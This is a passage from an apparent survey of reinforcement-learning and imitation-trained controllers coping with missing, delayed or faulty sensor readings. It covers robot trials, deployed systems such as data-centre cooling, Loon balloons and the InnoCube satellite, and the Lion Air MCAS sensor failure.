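2. It gives less weight to recorded actions that the network finds hard to predict. If δ is the distance between the predicted and the recorded action, the weight is exp(−βδ²). With β = 1, an error of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.96, and an error of 2 gives 0.02. Recorded rewards get the same treatment.
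3. When an error is far above the average, it replaces the recorded action or reward with the network's own prediction, permanently.

The table shows average scores from Xu and colleagues' tests on small, corrupted datasets, grouped by the kind of entry that contained errors. The errors were random, up to one standard deviation. Expert performance is a score of about 100.

| Method | Wrong states | Wrong actions | Wrong rewards |
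|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 2.8 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Plain imitation | 27.2 | 26.6 | 38.9 |
| Decision Transformer | 46.0 | 38.5 | 50.9 |
| RDT | 53.6 | 56.3 | 63.5 |

CQL, which was designed to make offline learning safer, did worst by far, partly because of the amount of data. In later tests on Hopper with wrong states, CQL scored 55.4 with the full dataset and 1.8 with a tenth of it, while RDT scored 56.6 and 40.8. RDT also stayed fairly stable when Xu and colleagues disturbed the readings again while the trained policy was running.

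RDT's smallest gain over the ordinary Decision Transformer is in the column for wrong states, which is the relevant one for sensor faults. This makes sense, since RDT corrects actions and rewards but not states. Its second and third steps are also risky for machines that lose readings. An action that saves the robot after a long gap in readings is rare and therefore hard to predict, so RDT may treat it as an error and remove it.

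*ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repairs the states as well. It uses diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise from data. A diffusion model trained in the usual way on a partly corrupted log soon learns to reproduce the errors, so ADG adds so much extra noise during training that the original errors hardly matter in comparison. This first model then estimates from a short stretch of the log how noisy its middle step is. Steps above a threshold count as corrupted. A second model learns from the remaining steps and repairs the corrupted ones, after which any offline method can train on the result.

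When the states were wrong, the repair raised the average score over 12 tasks from 45.0 to 58.3 for the ordinary Decision Transformer and from 51.9 to 57.8 for RDT, so the simple method did as well as the robust one once the log was repaired. When states, actions and rewards were all randomly corrupted, the Decision Transformer scored 41.0 with the repair, while RDT scored 51.8 without it. Liu, Yang and colleagues also tried deleting the corrupted steps. This did not fully restore performance even when they knew exactly which steps to delete, and it worked especially badly for the sequence models, which need unbroken episodes.

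The errors in both sets of experiments are scattered, so the steps around most corrupted ones are correct. A sensor that sticks for a minute corrupts the surrounding steps too, and a noise detector may rate a stretch of identical wrong values as cleaner than real data. A constant bias throughout the log would be even harder to find, though it may do no harm at first. A policy trained on readings that are 3 degrees too high has learned to act on those readings, and it may work well until someone recalibrates the sensor.

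## Trials on physical robots

Most physical trials of learned controllers with bad readings involve a camera on a walking robot or a robot arm. The policy usually runs on the robot or beside it. Readings are late because cameras and computers are slow, or missing because the researchers withheld them. A failed radio link is seldom the cause. Several recent trials use policies that learned by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning.

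### Late images on a four-legged robot

The delays in an early outdoor test arose naturally. Imai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Vision-Guided Quadrupedal Locomotion in the Wild with Multi-Modal Delay Randomization*, trained a policy in simulation with PPO and ran it on a Unitree A1, a small four-legged robot, with all computing on board. The policy used joint readings and images from a depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever is in front of it. The joint sensors delivered a reading every 2.5 milliseconds, and the camera delivered an image every 33 milliseconds. The policy network took about 40 milliseconds, one full control step, to compute an action.

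The training program imitated this mismatch by delaying the joint readings by a random time of up to 40 milliseconds in each episode. It also kept the last 16 images, split them into four consecutive groups and gave the policy one random image from each group. For comparison, Imai and colleagues trained two policies without random delays, one on the latest four images and one on every fourth image.

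The table shows the average distance each policy covered, probably in centimetres. A run ended when the robot fell or hit an obstacle head-on.

| Outdoor setting | Random delays | Latest four images | Every fourth image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered boxes | 860 | 445 | 358 |
| Dense boxes | 641 | 448 | 280 |
| Moving box | 973 | 506 | 380 |
| Forest | 993 | 734 | 572 |

Imai and colleagues do not give the number of runs, but averages such as 0.22 and 0.56 collisions suggest about nine per setting. They claim a gain in safety as well as distance. The policy trained with random delays had nearly the same number of collisions per run as the one using the latest four images, so it was safer only in that it travelled farther between collisions.

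### Climbing steps with fewer sensors

Plozza, Apostol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing*, removed sensors from a Unitree Go1, a similar robot. Its policy, also trained with PPO, receives the height of the ground at 77 points around the robot, taken from a map that the software builds from two depth cameras. To keep the map aligned, the software estimates how far the robot has moved since each measurement. It uses visual odometry, which tracks movement through camera images, and a small network, trained alongside the policy, that estimates the robot's speed.

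The researchers switched off visual odometry before the run, and in some tests also removed the rear depth camera. The robot then had to walk over a single wooden step at 0.5 metres per second. With everything working, it never failed on steps up to 17.5 cm, succeeded at least 80% of the time at 22.5 cm and could still manage 25 cm, roughly its physical limit. Without visual odometry, it again never failed up to 17.5 cm and succeeded 80% of the time at 22.5 cm, but its success rate fell on steps above 20 cm. It did noticeably worse when the rear camera was also removed. The paper does not say how many runs there were at each height, so the 80% figures may be based on as few as five runs.

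The rear camera helps because it points at the ground beneath the robot, where map errors matter most. Losing visual odometry raised the average map error from 1.16 to 1.42 cm with the rear camera, and from 1.32 to 1.98 cm without it. Although the two sensors measure different things, either can limit map error when the other is missing.

In another test, Plozza and colleagues replaced every height in the map with a default value, as if the whole map had failed. The robot followed speed commands as accurately as before, but this test did not involve climbing. They write that they have not yet tested failures of the depth sensors, for example on surfaces the cameras cannot detect. No sensor failed partway through a run, so the trials don't show what happens in the moments after a failure.

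### A switch for when the camera fails

RENet is a controller that handles failures during a run. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained it by reinforcement learning in simulation and tested it on a Go1. It has two estimators of the robot's situation. One uses depth images and the robot's internal sensors, and the other uses only the internal sensors. Each condenses its input into a short vector. The policy receives one of the two vectors, with zeros in place of the other.

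During training, the program alternates between the estimators on stairs and uneven ground. For gaps and high platforms it always uses images, because the robot can't cross these blind. On the real robot, the software chooses as follows:

1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and then rebuilds them, reconstructs the two latest depth images. It learned from simulated images, so it reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly.
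2. The software compares the reconstruction error with a threshold, the largest error that occurred in simulator tests. It sets a value v to 1 if the error is below the threshold and to 0 otherwise.
3. It smooths this value over time with P(t) = 0.9 · P(t−1) + 0.1 · v(t).
4. It uses the estimator with images while P is above 0.5, and the blind one otherwise.

Suppose P is 1 when something covers the camera. P then falls by 10% at each update and reaches 0.48 at the seventh, when the robot switches. A single bad image doesn't trigger the switch, which prevents the robot from jerking back and forth between estimators. Zhang and colleagues report a switching delay of less than 0.04 seconds, which is hard to reconcile with this formula. The image networks run ten times per second, and at that rate seven updates take 0.7 seconds.

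In one indoor trial, Zhang and colleagues covered the camera of a robot running RENet, and the robot switched to its blind estimator and crossed uneven ground. Outdoors, the robot switched when dense grass blocked its view and switched back on open ground. Each of these results comes from a single plotted run. The researchers repeated each obstacle test ten times, but those tests compared RENet with other controllers while the camera was working. The robot also completed, without help, a 25-minute, one-kilometre course with grass, stairs, a slope and gaps.

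RENet was compared with an estimator that always used images, but only in simulation and on flat ground. The simulated robots without the switch wobbled under mild image noise and fell under heavy noise, while those with RENet kept walking. The switch clearly works on physical robots, but the number of falls it prevents on them has not been measured.

The real robot also switched when nothing was broken. Its camera cannot measure distances below about 10 cm, but the simulated camera could, so images taken close to the edge of a high step were unfamiliar. The robot still climbed the steps. A frozen image could go undetected, as with Zollicoffer and colleagues' single-camera check, because RENet also learned to stand still, and a robot standing still produces identical images in a row. The trials did not include this fault.

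### Black and frozen images

Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, compared frozen with missing camera images on a WidowX robot arm. The policy was π0.5, a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns images and a written instruction into movements. It learned from demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. The arm had to put a block in a bowl, using one camera that showed the whole scene and another on its wrist. Each fault lasted the whole trial.

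| Fault | Successes in ten trials |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Scene camera black | 9 |
| Scene camera frozen | 5 |
| Wrist camera black | 0 |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0 |

If the two scene-camera faults were equally harmful, a difference this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 7% of the time. But Suh and colleagues found the same ranking in simulation with far more trials. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had found the reverse at low fault levels, where stuck sensors did less harm than sensors that dropped to zero. Duration probably explains the difference. In Suh and colleagues' simulations, a frozen wrist image led to nearly normal commands for the first 20 steps, but by steps 50 to 79 the commands had almost nothing in common with normal ones. An image that has just frozen is still roughly right, but a policy that keeps using it makes larger and larger errors.

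The policy could still succeed when the scene camera failed because it also received the arm's joint readings. A version without these readings failed in all 20 trials with a black or frozen scene image. The readings could not make up for losing the wrist camera, presumably because joint angles don't show where the block is.

Success rates also leave out some of the damage that faults cause. In two of the nine successful trials with a black scene image, the arm touched something other than the block. In one set of simulated tasks where the wrist image was faulty from the start, 21% of episodes succeeded with a black image and none with a frozen one. Contact force would matter more to a person standing near the arm, and sustained forces above 100 newtons occurred in none of the episodes with black images but in 36% of those with frozen ones.

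### Training without the dominant sense

*Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (Shikada, Osamura and colleagues, 2026) tested another imitation-trained policy on CobotMagic, a robot with two arms and three cameras. The six tasks included folding a towel and pulling out a plug. The policy plans a short sequence of actions, called a *chunk*, each time it runs. The researchers hid all three camera images for 10% of the chunks, chosen at random, and ran five trials per task.

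The training method hides the kind of input the policy relies on most. The policy has three kinds: images, the written instruction and motor currents, which indicate how hard the arms are pushing. At each training step, the program measures how much of the network's attention goes to each kind, then hides the kind with the largest share in up to 60% of the examples at the next step. Another term in the training loss rewards an even spread of attention.

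| Training | All images | Images lost in 10% of chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Hide the dominant input | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Hide an input at random | 4 of 30 | Not tested |

The gap between 2 and 15 successes is too large to attribute to chance. But the method reduced performance on at least one task. With all images available, its policy never closed a zipper, while the ordinary policy did so in three of five trials. The total stayed at 15 because a gain on one task offset losses on two others.

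Stahlhofen and colleagues' adversary needed many extra trials to find the most damaging reading to hide, whereas Shikada and colleagues read the attention weights directly from the network without extra trials. However, attention is only a rough guide to damage. The experiment also doesn't show that choosing the dominant input caused the improvement, because the random version also left out the term for spreading attention evenly.

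### Following a distant operator

In teleoperation, an operator moves one robot, the leader, and a second robot elsewhere, the follower, copies it. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays* (Deng and Yang, 2026) studied this with the Franka Panda, a robot arm with seven joints. The follower receives the leader's position late and at irregular intervals. If its controller uses each reading as it arrives, the target position jumps, the target's calculated speed jumps even more, and the arm vibrates.

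An LSTM, the recurrent network that Noronha and Liang also tested, fills in the missing movement. When a delayed reading arrives, the software discards its earlier predictions and restarts from that reading. It then adds one small predicted movement after another, each covering 4 milliseconds, until it reaches the present. A reading that is 240 milliseconds old needs 60 such steps. A standard controller calculates the motor torques needed to follow the reconstructed leader, and a policy trained with SAC adds a correction:

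total torque = calculated torque + learned correction.

Because the correction is small, a mistake by the learned policy has a limited effect on the arm. Both networks trained entirely in simulation.

In their hardest test, Deng and Yang set the total delay to vary at random between 90 and 290 milliseconds. The leader followed a programmed looping path about 40 cm wide, with no human operator. On the physical arm, the follower was off by 4.5 cm on average and 7.8 cm at worst. They do not say how many hardware runs they did.

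The abstract says that experiments on the physical robot show a clear advantage over earlier methods, but the comparison took place only in simulation. The average error in simulation was 3.7 cm, against 10.0 cm for an earlier learned method and 67 cm for a standard controller without prediction. Variation in the delay had little effect by itself. With the same average delay but a range of only 170 to 210 milliseconds, the error was 3.6 cm. It rose to 5.0 cm when the average delay was 270 milliseconds.

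Deng and Yang did not test the LSTM without the learned correction, so the share of the improvement due to reinforcement learning is unknown. The LSTM also trained on looping paths, which are fairly easy to extrapolate. A surgeon's sudden stop would be harder to predict.

### Large models on a remote computer

Vision-language-action models are often too large for a robot's own computer, so they run on a server. In *AsyncShield*, Yang, Chu and colleagues (2026) steered a four-legged Unitree Go2 with three such models in turn, over a real Wi-Fi connection with a round trip of about 200 milliseconds. The model receives an image and sends back *waypoints*, positions for the robot to walk to. By the time they arrive, the robot has moved, so their positions relative to it are wrong.

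The robot corrects for this by storing its recent positions and looking up where it was when it took the image. If a waypoint was 1 metre ahead then and the robot has since walked 40 cm towards it, the waypoint is now 60 cm ahead. A small policy on the robot receives the corrected path and laser scanner readings, and steers along the path while avoiding obstacles. Yang and colleagues trained only this policy by reinforcement learning, in simulation, and left the large models unchanged.

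The researchers ran 20 trials of each model with the on-board software and 20 without, five in each of four settings: crowds, narrow corridors, doorways and a bad network. In the last setting, they added a delay of 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

| Task of the remote model | Model alone | With on-board software |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 6 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Follow a person | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Find an object | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

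The improvement is large, but much of it may not come from coping better with bad networks. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, following the waypoints directly succeeded in 20% of episodes even with a steady 200-millisecond delay and no losses, compared with 80% for the full system. A worse network reduced both figures by just over three percentage points. The on-board software also uses a laser scanner and obstacle avoidance, which would help on any network. Removing the position correction, however, cut success on the worse simulated network from 77% to 37%.

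*Asynchronous Robot Policies* (2026) describes a similar split, in which a large model slowly updates a memory that a small, fast network uses to control the robot. This suits remote control because the part that needs fresh readings can stay on the robot. A faster server does not fully replace this arrangement. In *Acting While Understanding* (2026), a redesign raised a π0.5 server's output from 8.7 to 19.7 updates per second, but communication and control overhead still made steady control at 20 per second less reliable.

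Slow computing has the same effect as a slow link, because the robot has to plan its next chunk of actions from an old image while it carries out the current one. *DelayOPSD* (2026) trains a policy given old images to imitate the same policy given current ones, which is again imitation rather than reinforcement learning. On a real robot, it raised success from 46% to 62%. In simulation with a ten-step delay, such training helped only when it used the policy's own delayed trials, which gave 78.7% success, compared with 70.2% for training on demonstrations and 70.4% for ignoring the delay. The actions chosen from old and current images hardly differed on demonstrations, but they differed a great deal once the policy's own late actions had led it into trouble. These results support the concern about OnDeFog's loss-free trials.

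None of these physical trials used a policy trained by reinforcement learning to control a robot over a failing link. Yang and colleagues ran their learned policy on the robot itself, and Deng and Yang ran theirs next to the follower arm. *CALF* comes closest because it ran learned policies across a real network, but its test task was CartPole, a pole-balancing benchmark that normally runs in simulation. The performance of policies trained without network faults collapsed over real Wi-Fi. Training with constant delays recovered some of the lost performance, and adding varying delays and packet loss to the training recovered most of it.

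### How simulation and hardware compare

The table shows results from simulation alongside results from physical robots. The tasks match only loosely, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the absolute values.

| Comparison | Simulation | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues: distance among moving obstacles, with random delays in training | 1.9 times as far as without | 1.9 times as far |
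| The same policies: contact with obstacles | 79% fewer steps in contact | Same number of collisions |
| Deng and Yang: average error | 3.7 cm | 4.5 cm |
| Yang and colleagues: success without and with on-board software | 17% and 77% | 32% and 85% |
| Suh and colleagues: success with scene camera black and frozen | 29% and under 10% | 90% and 50% |
| *DelayOPSD*: success before and after training | 70% and 79% | 46% and 62% |

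Methods that handled late readings well in simulation generally did so on hardware too, which is encouraging given how predictable the simulated robots were. Safety results carried over less well. The table shows this for collisions. Suh and colleagues also found that frozen images pushed simulated arms towards their joint limits but did not consistently have this effect on the real arm.

Simulation results were a poor basis for choosing how much variation to include in training. The policy that Plozza and colleagues trained with the least varied simulated robots earned the highest simulated reward but did badly on real steps. Another policy, trained without constant errors in the height map, scored almost as well as the best version in simulation but climbed worse on the robot.

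### Long outages and combined failures

Few trials on physical robots have tested the loss of a radio link for several seconds. Yang and colleagues simulated outages of one to two seconds and 15% packet loss, but on the real robot they introduced only delays. Their on-board policy uses five path points spaced 20 cm apart, which cover one metre. At half a metre per second, the robot would reach the last point after about two seconds. In a longer outage, it would need another way to decide whether to stop, because the path points don't determine that. If a remote policy instead sent joint commands 50 times per second, a walking robot would run out of commands almost as soon as the link failed.

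Tests of several sensors failing together are also rare. Shikada and colleagues hid three cameras at once, but chose whether to hide them independently for each chunk, so the cameras stayed hidden for an average of 1.1 chunks at a time. The motor currents also remained available. Plozza and colleagues removed two sources of information together, but before the robot set off. No trial combined a broken sensor with a bad link or an external push, although *SafeFall* found that real falls typically have combined causes.

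## Experience with deployed systems

Deep reinforcement learning was already being used for remote control in the real world before 2023. More than two years earlier, a learned policy in a data centre was steering balloons through the stratosphere, and by 2022 another had run the cooling plants of a university and a commercial building. These systems change slowly and come to little harm if no command arrives for a few minutes. In the abstract of the DeFog paper, Hu and colleagues write that remote control by deep reinforcement learning in the real world "is yet to come". That was already wrong in 2023 if read literally, but there seems to be no published account of a learned policy in regular service that remotely controls a machine that can crash within seconds, such as the drone in their opening example.

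### Cooling from the cloud

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cloud program that, by August 2018, was controlling the cooling of several Google data centres. Every five minutes, the program took a snapshot from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The program discarded actions that broke a safety limit or in which it had little confidence, then sent the best remaining one to the data centre. A local control system checked the action against its own limits before carrying it out. If the program broke a limit, the plant switched automatically to a neutral state, and the operators could return to conventional rules at any time. The energy saving grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months.

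The data centre cooling program may have used predictive control rather than reinforcement learning, so *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as reinforcement learning without a public primary source. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), who include DeepMind and Google staff, call their own algorithm similar to the one in the data centres, which is some evidence that the program did use reinforcement learning. The difference between the two methods is small in any case, because their learned value function looks only 15 minutes (three steps) ahead.

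Gamble and Gao list constant communication between the cloud and the plant as one of eight safety mechanisms, but they don't explain what the program did when communication failed or a sensor gave no reading. Luo and colleagues say more about such failures. They tested their controller, BCOOLER, for three months at each of two sites, in partnership with Trane, a company that supplies building management systems. Each site had a chiller plant, which cools water used to cool the air in the buildings.

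Every five minutes, BCOOLER received 50 readings and had about a minute to choose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. It generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination and its effect on 24 quantities that had to stay within limits. The program discarded combinations that were likely to break a limit and usually chose the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. When the ten networks disagreed, it assumed a worse outcome.

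Most of the settings were targets, which local controllers in the plant then worked to reach. This is probably the main reason the plant could tolerate a poor link. If one recommendation was lost, the chillers could continue towards their previous targets, and a building warms up very little in five minutes. Luo and colleagues do not describe the link or report how often it failed.

### Missing and miscalibrated sensors in the buildings

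Luo and colleagues found missing sensor readings, stuck sensors, sudden jumps, physically impossible values and readings in the wrong units. When preparing the training data, they recalculated some of the bad values or inferred them from other sensors, and left out the ones they couldn't repair.

While BCOOLER was running, automatic checks caught many of the same faults. If a reading was missing from the current five-minute window, the program used an older one from within a set period. This method, hold-last-value with a time limit, suits a plant whose temperatures change slowly. Other faults became apparent only when engineers watched the controller closely or after the plant had rejected it.

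The conventional rules controlled the plant by default, and BCOOLER took over only after an operator flipped a switch. The plant returned to the rules automatically if BCOOLER exceeded a limit by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action. Engineers could also switch it off by hand. After a manual shutoff, and apparently after an automatic one, someone had to flip the switch again to restart BCOOLER, so an outage could mean hours of lost energy savings without making the building unsafe.

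This arrangement may also catch some unannounced sensor faults. A strange reading can put the ten networks outside the range of their training data, where they tend to disagree. The program then assumes worse outcomes for all combinations and may reject them all, which returns control to the rules. A sensor frozen at a plausible value would not have this effect.

BCOOLER also learned to work around a miscalibrated sensor. A sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, which the program used to check the temperature limit. To get water at the limit of 45°F, BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F. This saved energy, but if a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water at 47°F, above the limit. Luo and colleagues saw chiller sensor readings jump after a recalibration. BCOOLER retrained every day, but one day adds only about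 3% to a month of data, so it could take a while to unlearn the old offset unless its networks had learned to infer the offset from current readings.

The trials also showed a risk of learning from logs. Luo and colleagues had roughly ten times as much data from the conventional controller as from BCOOLER, yet they eventually trained on BCOOLER's data alone. The conventional rules nearly always chose the same settings in the same conditions, so networks trained on those logs learned to ignore the settings and predict energy use from the weather and the cooling load. BCOOLER's data were more varied, partly because it made an exploratory choice 5% of the time. DeFog avoids this problem because it only imitates recorded actions.

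BCOOLER saved about 9% of the energy at the university and 13% at the commercial building, compared with the conventional rules, which ran on alternate days. According to the survey, the two field experiments it reviewed do not establish that a broad, lasting rollout took place.

### Balloons steered from a data centre

Loon, a company owned by Alphabet, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. The balloons could control only their altitude, so they steered by moving to a height where the wind blew in a useful direction. Candido (2020), who was Loon's chief technology officer, describes in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* how a learned policy took over the steering.

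The learned policy was trained on tens of millions of simulated flight hours. In July 2019, it steered a balloon over Peru while the older software steered another nearby, and the learned policy stayed closer to its target. A longer test over the Pacific covered nearly 3,000 flight hours in 39 days. The balloons aimed to stay within 50 km of a fixed point, and the learned policy kept its balloons within range more often and used less power. Loon then introduced it into normal operations.

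The fleet control system controlled the balloons remotely, running the policy "minute by minute" in a data centre, and a separate safety layer restricted what the policy could do. Candido does not describe the link to the balloons or what a balloon did when the link failed. Loon's *1 Million Hours of Stratospheric Flight*, which dates from before the learned policy entered normal service, adds that flight engineers monitored every balloon around the clock.

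A balloon can probably go a long time without commands, since it stays in the air without them. In a wind of 10 metres per second, it drifts 600 metres in a minute and 36 km in an hour, so if it starts at the centre of its 50 km circle, it is still inside after an hour.

Missing information was the main difficulty for Loon's balloon controller. A balloon measures the wind only along its own path, while the policy also needs to know the wind at other heights. Forecasts fill the gap, but they can be wrong. Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, cite forecast errors and sparse wind measurements as reasons why conventional control techniques don't suit the problem. Loon is good evidence that a learned policy can work for months with most of the relevant state hidden. However, the policy faced the same kind of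 gaps in training as in service, which makes them easier to handle than a sensor that suddenly fails.

### A learned controller on board a satellite

InnoCube is a 4.2 kg satellite built by the University of Würzburg and TU Berlin. It turns by speeding up or slowing down three small internal wheels. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) used only simulation to train a policy for turning the satellite, then uploaded it to InnoCube, which ran it on a small on-board processor. The policy acted once per second, and its input contained the two most recent states and the last action.

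In the first test, on 30 October 2025, the satellite turned to its target and settled within 1 degree after 114 seconds. Djebko and colleagues describe this as the first time an AI-based controller had turned a spacecraft in orbit.

The wheels had problems that the simulation had not included. On 15 December, one wheel's measured speed jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute (rpm) although the satellite's motion did not change, so the reading was false. Wheel speeds were among the policy's inputs. Each wheel could also fail to respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds after being switched on, equivalent to losing 20 commands in a row. On 13 December, the three wheels started one after another while the satellite was turning at about 6 degrees per second, and it still settled within 58 seconds.

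These results are encouraging, but a satellite tolerates lost commands well. Without commands, it keeps turning at nearly the same speed, so its pointing error grows by about the same amount each second, whereas the error of the a = 1.2 machine would multiply by 38 in 20 steps. The discrepancies also seem to have slowed the satellite's manoeuvres. In a series of seven manoeuvres in orbit, it took 66 seconds on average to settle, compared with 34 seconds in a simulation of the same manoeuvres.

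A separate program, the Safety Cage, monitored the satellite's sensors and switched off the policy if a wheel or the satellite itself turned too fast. The satellite then went into an idle state in which the wheels received no commands. It could tumble safely in this state because solar panels on all its long sides kept it powered. An operator had to reset the system before the next experiment.

The Safety Cage never intervened, though in principle a false reading could have triggered it. One wheel had a limit of 700 rpm, so a false jump of 185 rpm would have put it over the limit when it was running at a harmless 550 rpm.

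A gyroscope error would be harder to catch. InnoCube has no accurate absolute reference for its direction, so in these tests its software calculated the direction by adding up the gyroscope's readings, and Djebko and colleagues measured the pointing error the same way. If the gyroscope drifts, the policy turns the satellite to follow the drift, and the recorded error stays close to zero. Before calibration, one axis was off by 0.76 degrees per second. Uncorrected, that would turn the satellite by 46 degrees in a minute while the recorded data showed it on target. Calibration removed most of this error, but the accuracy of better than 1 degree is still relative to the direction calculated from the gyroscope, which may differ from the satellite's true direction.

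| System | Where the policy ran | Time between actions | Missing or wrong readings | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data centres | Remote, in the cloud | 5 minutes | Not described | Neutral state or local rules |
| BCOOLER | Remote | 5 minutes | Older readings filled short gaps; checks caught many faults | Local rules |
| Loon balloons | Remote, in a data centre | "Minute by minute" | Forecasts stood in for unmeasured winds | Safety layer; lost-link procedure not described |
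| InnoCube | On board | 1 second | False wheel speeds occurred, with little effect | Idle state |

### How long real links fail

A policy running on the ground could have controlled InnoCube only briefly, because a pass over the ground station lasted at most about 12 minutes. At the satellite's height of roughly 520 km, an orbit takes about 95 minutes, so a single ground station would be out of contact for at least 83 minutes per orbit. The outages still limited the experiments at first, because operators could send commands only during a pass. This ruled out a test that needed more than 2,000 seconds. Later, the satellite could carry out a stored list of commands while out of contact.

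Links on the ground usually fail for shorter periods. Ramstedt and colleagues recorded Wi-Fi delays of up to one second from a flying robot. Indoors, plasterboard walls block few packets, while concrete can block nearly all of them. On a mobile network, a moving vehicle also has to switch base stations, which can briefly interrupt the connection.

The effect of an outage depends on how often the policy acts. A one-second delay is one step for InnoCube's policy, 1/300 of a step for the cooling controllers, and 50 steps for a policy that sends 50 commands per second. The successful remote systems had so much time between actions that an ordinary network delay hardly affected them, so their success is not evidence that a learned policy can handle long runs of missing frames.

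### What a small drone does without commands

Small drones often use separate channels for commands and video. Video needs far more bandwidth, so it tends to fail first. A remote policy that steers by camera could then stop receiving images while its commands still reach the drone, which is the case Hu and colleagues studied. In narrow spaces, losing video may well be worse than losing commands, because the pilot or policy needs the images to time turns.

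When a command packet is lost, many small drones keep executing the last velocity command they received until contact returns. The drone's own flight controller keeps it level and in the air. At 2 metres per second with ten commands per second, a drone flies 20 cm on an old command after one lost packet, and 2 metres during a one-second outage. Continuing on an old command does no harm in an open field, but in a corridor it can cause a collision, especially if the outage starts just before a turn.

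Other drones land automatically when the loss becomes severe. This is safer in a building but ends the mission, and someone may have to retrieve the drone from a mine or a sewer. A drone can also hover in place if it can measure its own position without outside help. Satellite navigation often doesn't work indoors or underground, where the radio link is also at its worst.

How the drone responds to lost commands also matters for a remote policy such as DeFog, which relies on a record of its own recent actions. During an outage of the command link, the policy might send "left, left, stop" while the drone repeats "forward" three times. If the drone acknowledges each command it receives and the policy's software is programmed with the drone's rule for replacing lost commands, the software can change the record to "forward" three times. Acknowledgements can also be lost, so it would be better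 for the drone to report, once contact returns, which commands it carried out.

### A single faulty sensor in an airliner

The worst documented consequences of trusting one sensor come from conventional automation rather than learned controllers. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea shortly after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board.

The aircraft had two sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The left one read about 21 degrees too high because it was miscalibrated. An automatic function called MCAS, meant to prevent the nose from rising too far, used only this sensor and pushed the nose down in response to the false reading. The pilots brought the nose back up, but the reading was still high, so a few seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. This happened more than 20 times before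 the pilots lost control. Less than five months later, false readings from one sensor set off MCAS on another 737 MAX, in Ethiopia, and 157 people died.

The fault on the Lion Air aircraft was nearly a constant bias, one of the simplest kinds of sensor fault. The right-hand sensor was working, so comparing the two would have revealed the disagreement immediately. The comparison would not have shown which sensor was wrong, but MCAS could have stayed inactive either way, since the aircraft can fly without it. Boeing later changed the software to compare the two sensors and keep MCAS inactive if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.

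When two sensors disagree, a walking robot or a drone needs a third source of information or a simpler controller that works without the doubtful reading, because it can't simply switch off the policy that steers it. In the cooling plants, the conventional rules provided such a controller.

A fallback also has to start in time. The same aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, the day before the crash. That crew cut the power to the motor that MCAS used, adjusted the tail by hand and reached their destination. The fallback worked only because people recognised that they needed it. BCOOLER's automatic hand-back depends on sensors instead of people. If the sensor on the main supply pipe read too low, the policy and the limit check would both accept water that was too warm.

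### What the operators' accounts leave out

All these accounts describe a policy together with its checks, its fallback and the people who monitored it. Luo and colleagues write that they did not have time to test the parts of BCOOLER separately. The trials therefore do not show how the policy would have performed without look-back when readings were missing, or how much of its reliability came from the engineers who debugged the data.

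Luo and colleagues' method of measuring savings may also hide failures. They excluded the two hours after each change of controller so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other. This is reasonable for a planned change at the end of a day. But if they also excluded the two hours after the plant rejected BCOOLER, the analysis leaves out the aftermath of its failures. They mention that such rejections happened but not how often.

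The small number of trials is another limitation. Djebko and colleagues describe 16 manoeuvres with the learned controller, and the Safety Cage did not intervene in any of them. Even if the manoeuvres were independent, the true intervention rate could be as high as about 17% (at the 95% confidence level). The idle state has also not been tested as a response to a real failure of the policy.

Most authors worked for the operator or built the controller, and had little reason to publish a trial that went badly. A company that tried a learned controller and quietly returned to its old one would not appear in this literature.

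Raw data would help more than further reports of success. Djebko and colleagues have published their recordings, but these contain only one sample every two seconds, so they miss every other action of the policy. *The Loon Collection*, from X, the Alphabet laboratory where Loon began, includes sensor data from nearly 2,100 flights between 2011 and 2021. Researchers could search this data for gaps and compare what the balloons did before and after them. To judge the policy itself, they would also need to know which readings reached it, which commands it sent and when a fallback was in control.

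## Which test settings reveal the failures

A policy that does well at a 90% drop rate may still fail when the link is silent for one second. A test reveals this only if its outages last long enough in real time and its performance measure registers rare falls. Many published tests miss at least one of these conditions.

### What each kind of test can expose

| Test design | Failure it can expose | What it can miss |
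|---|---|---|
| Train on complete readings, test with faults | Reliance on readings that always arrived in training | Whether practice would have solved the problem |
| Train and test with the same faults | Harm that remains despite practice | Response to an unfamiliar fault |
| Sweep over drop rates | Roughly how much scattered loss the policy tolerates | Long outages at low drop rates |
| Test with a fault pattern absent from training | Behaviour that suits only the training pattern | Faults unlike either pattern |
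| Losses in bursts | Drift during long gaps | Reliance on a single sensor |
| Loss of single sensors | Reliance on one reading | Loss of the whole frame |
| Wrong values without warning | Trust in a faulty sensor | Ability to manage once the fault is known |
| Lost commands | Errors in the policy's record of its own actions | Faults on the sensor side |
| Worst-case faults | A rare but serious weak point | How often that fault occurs |

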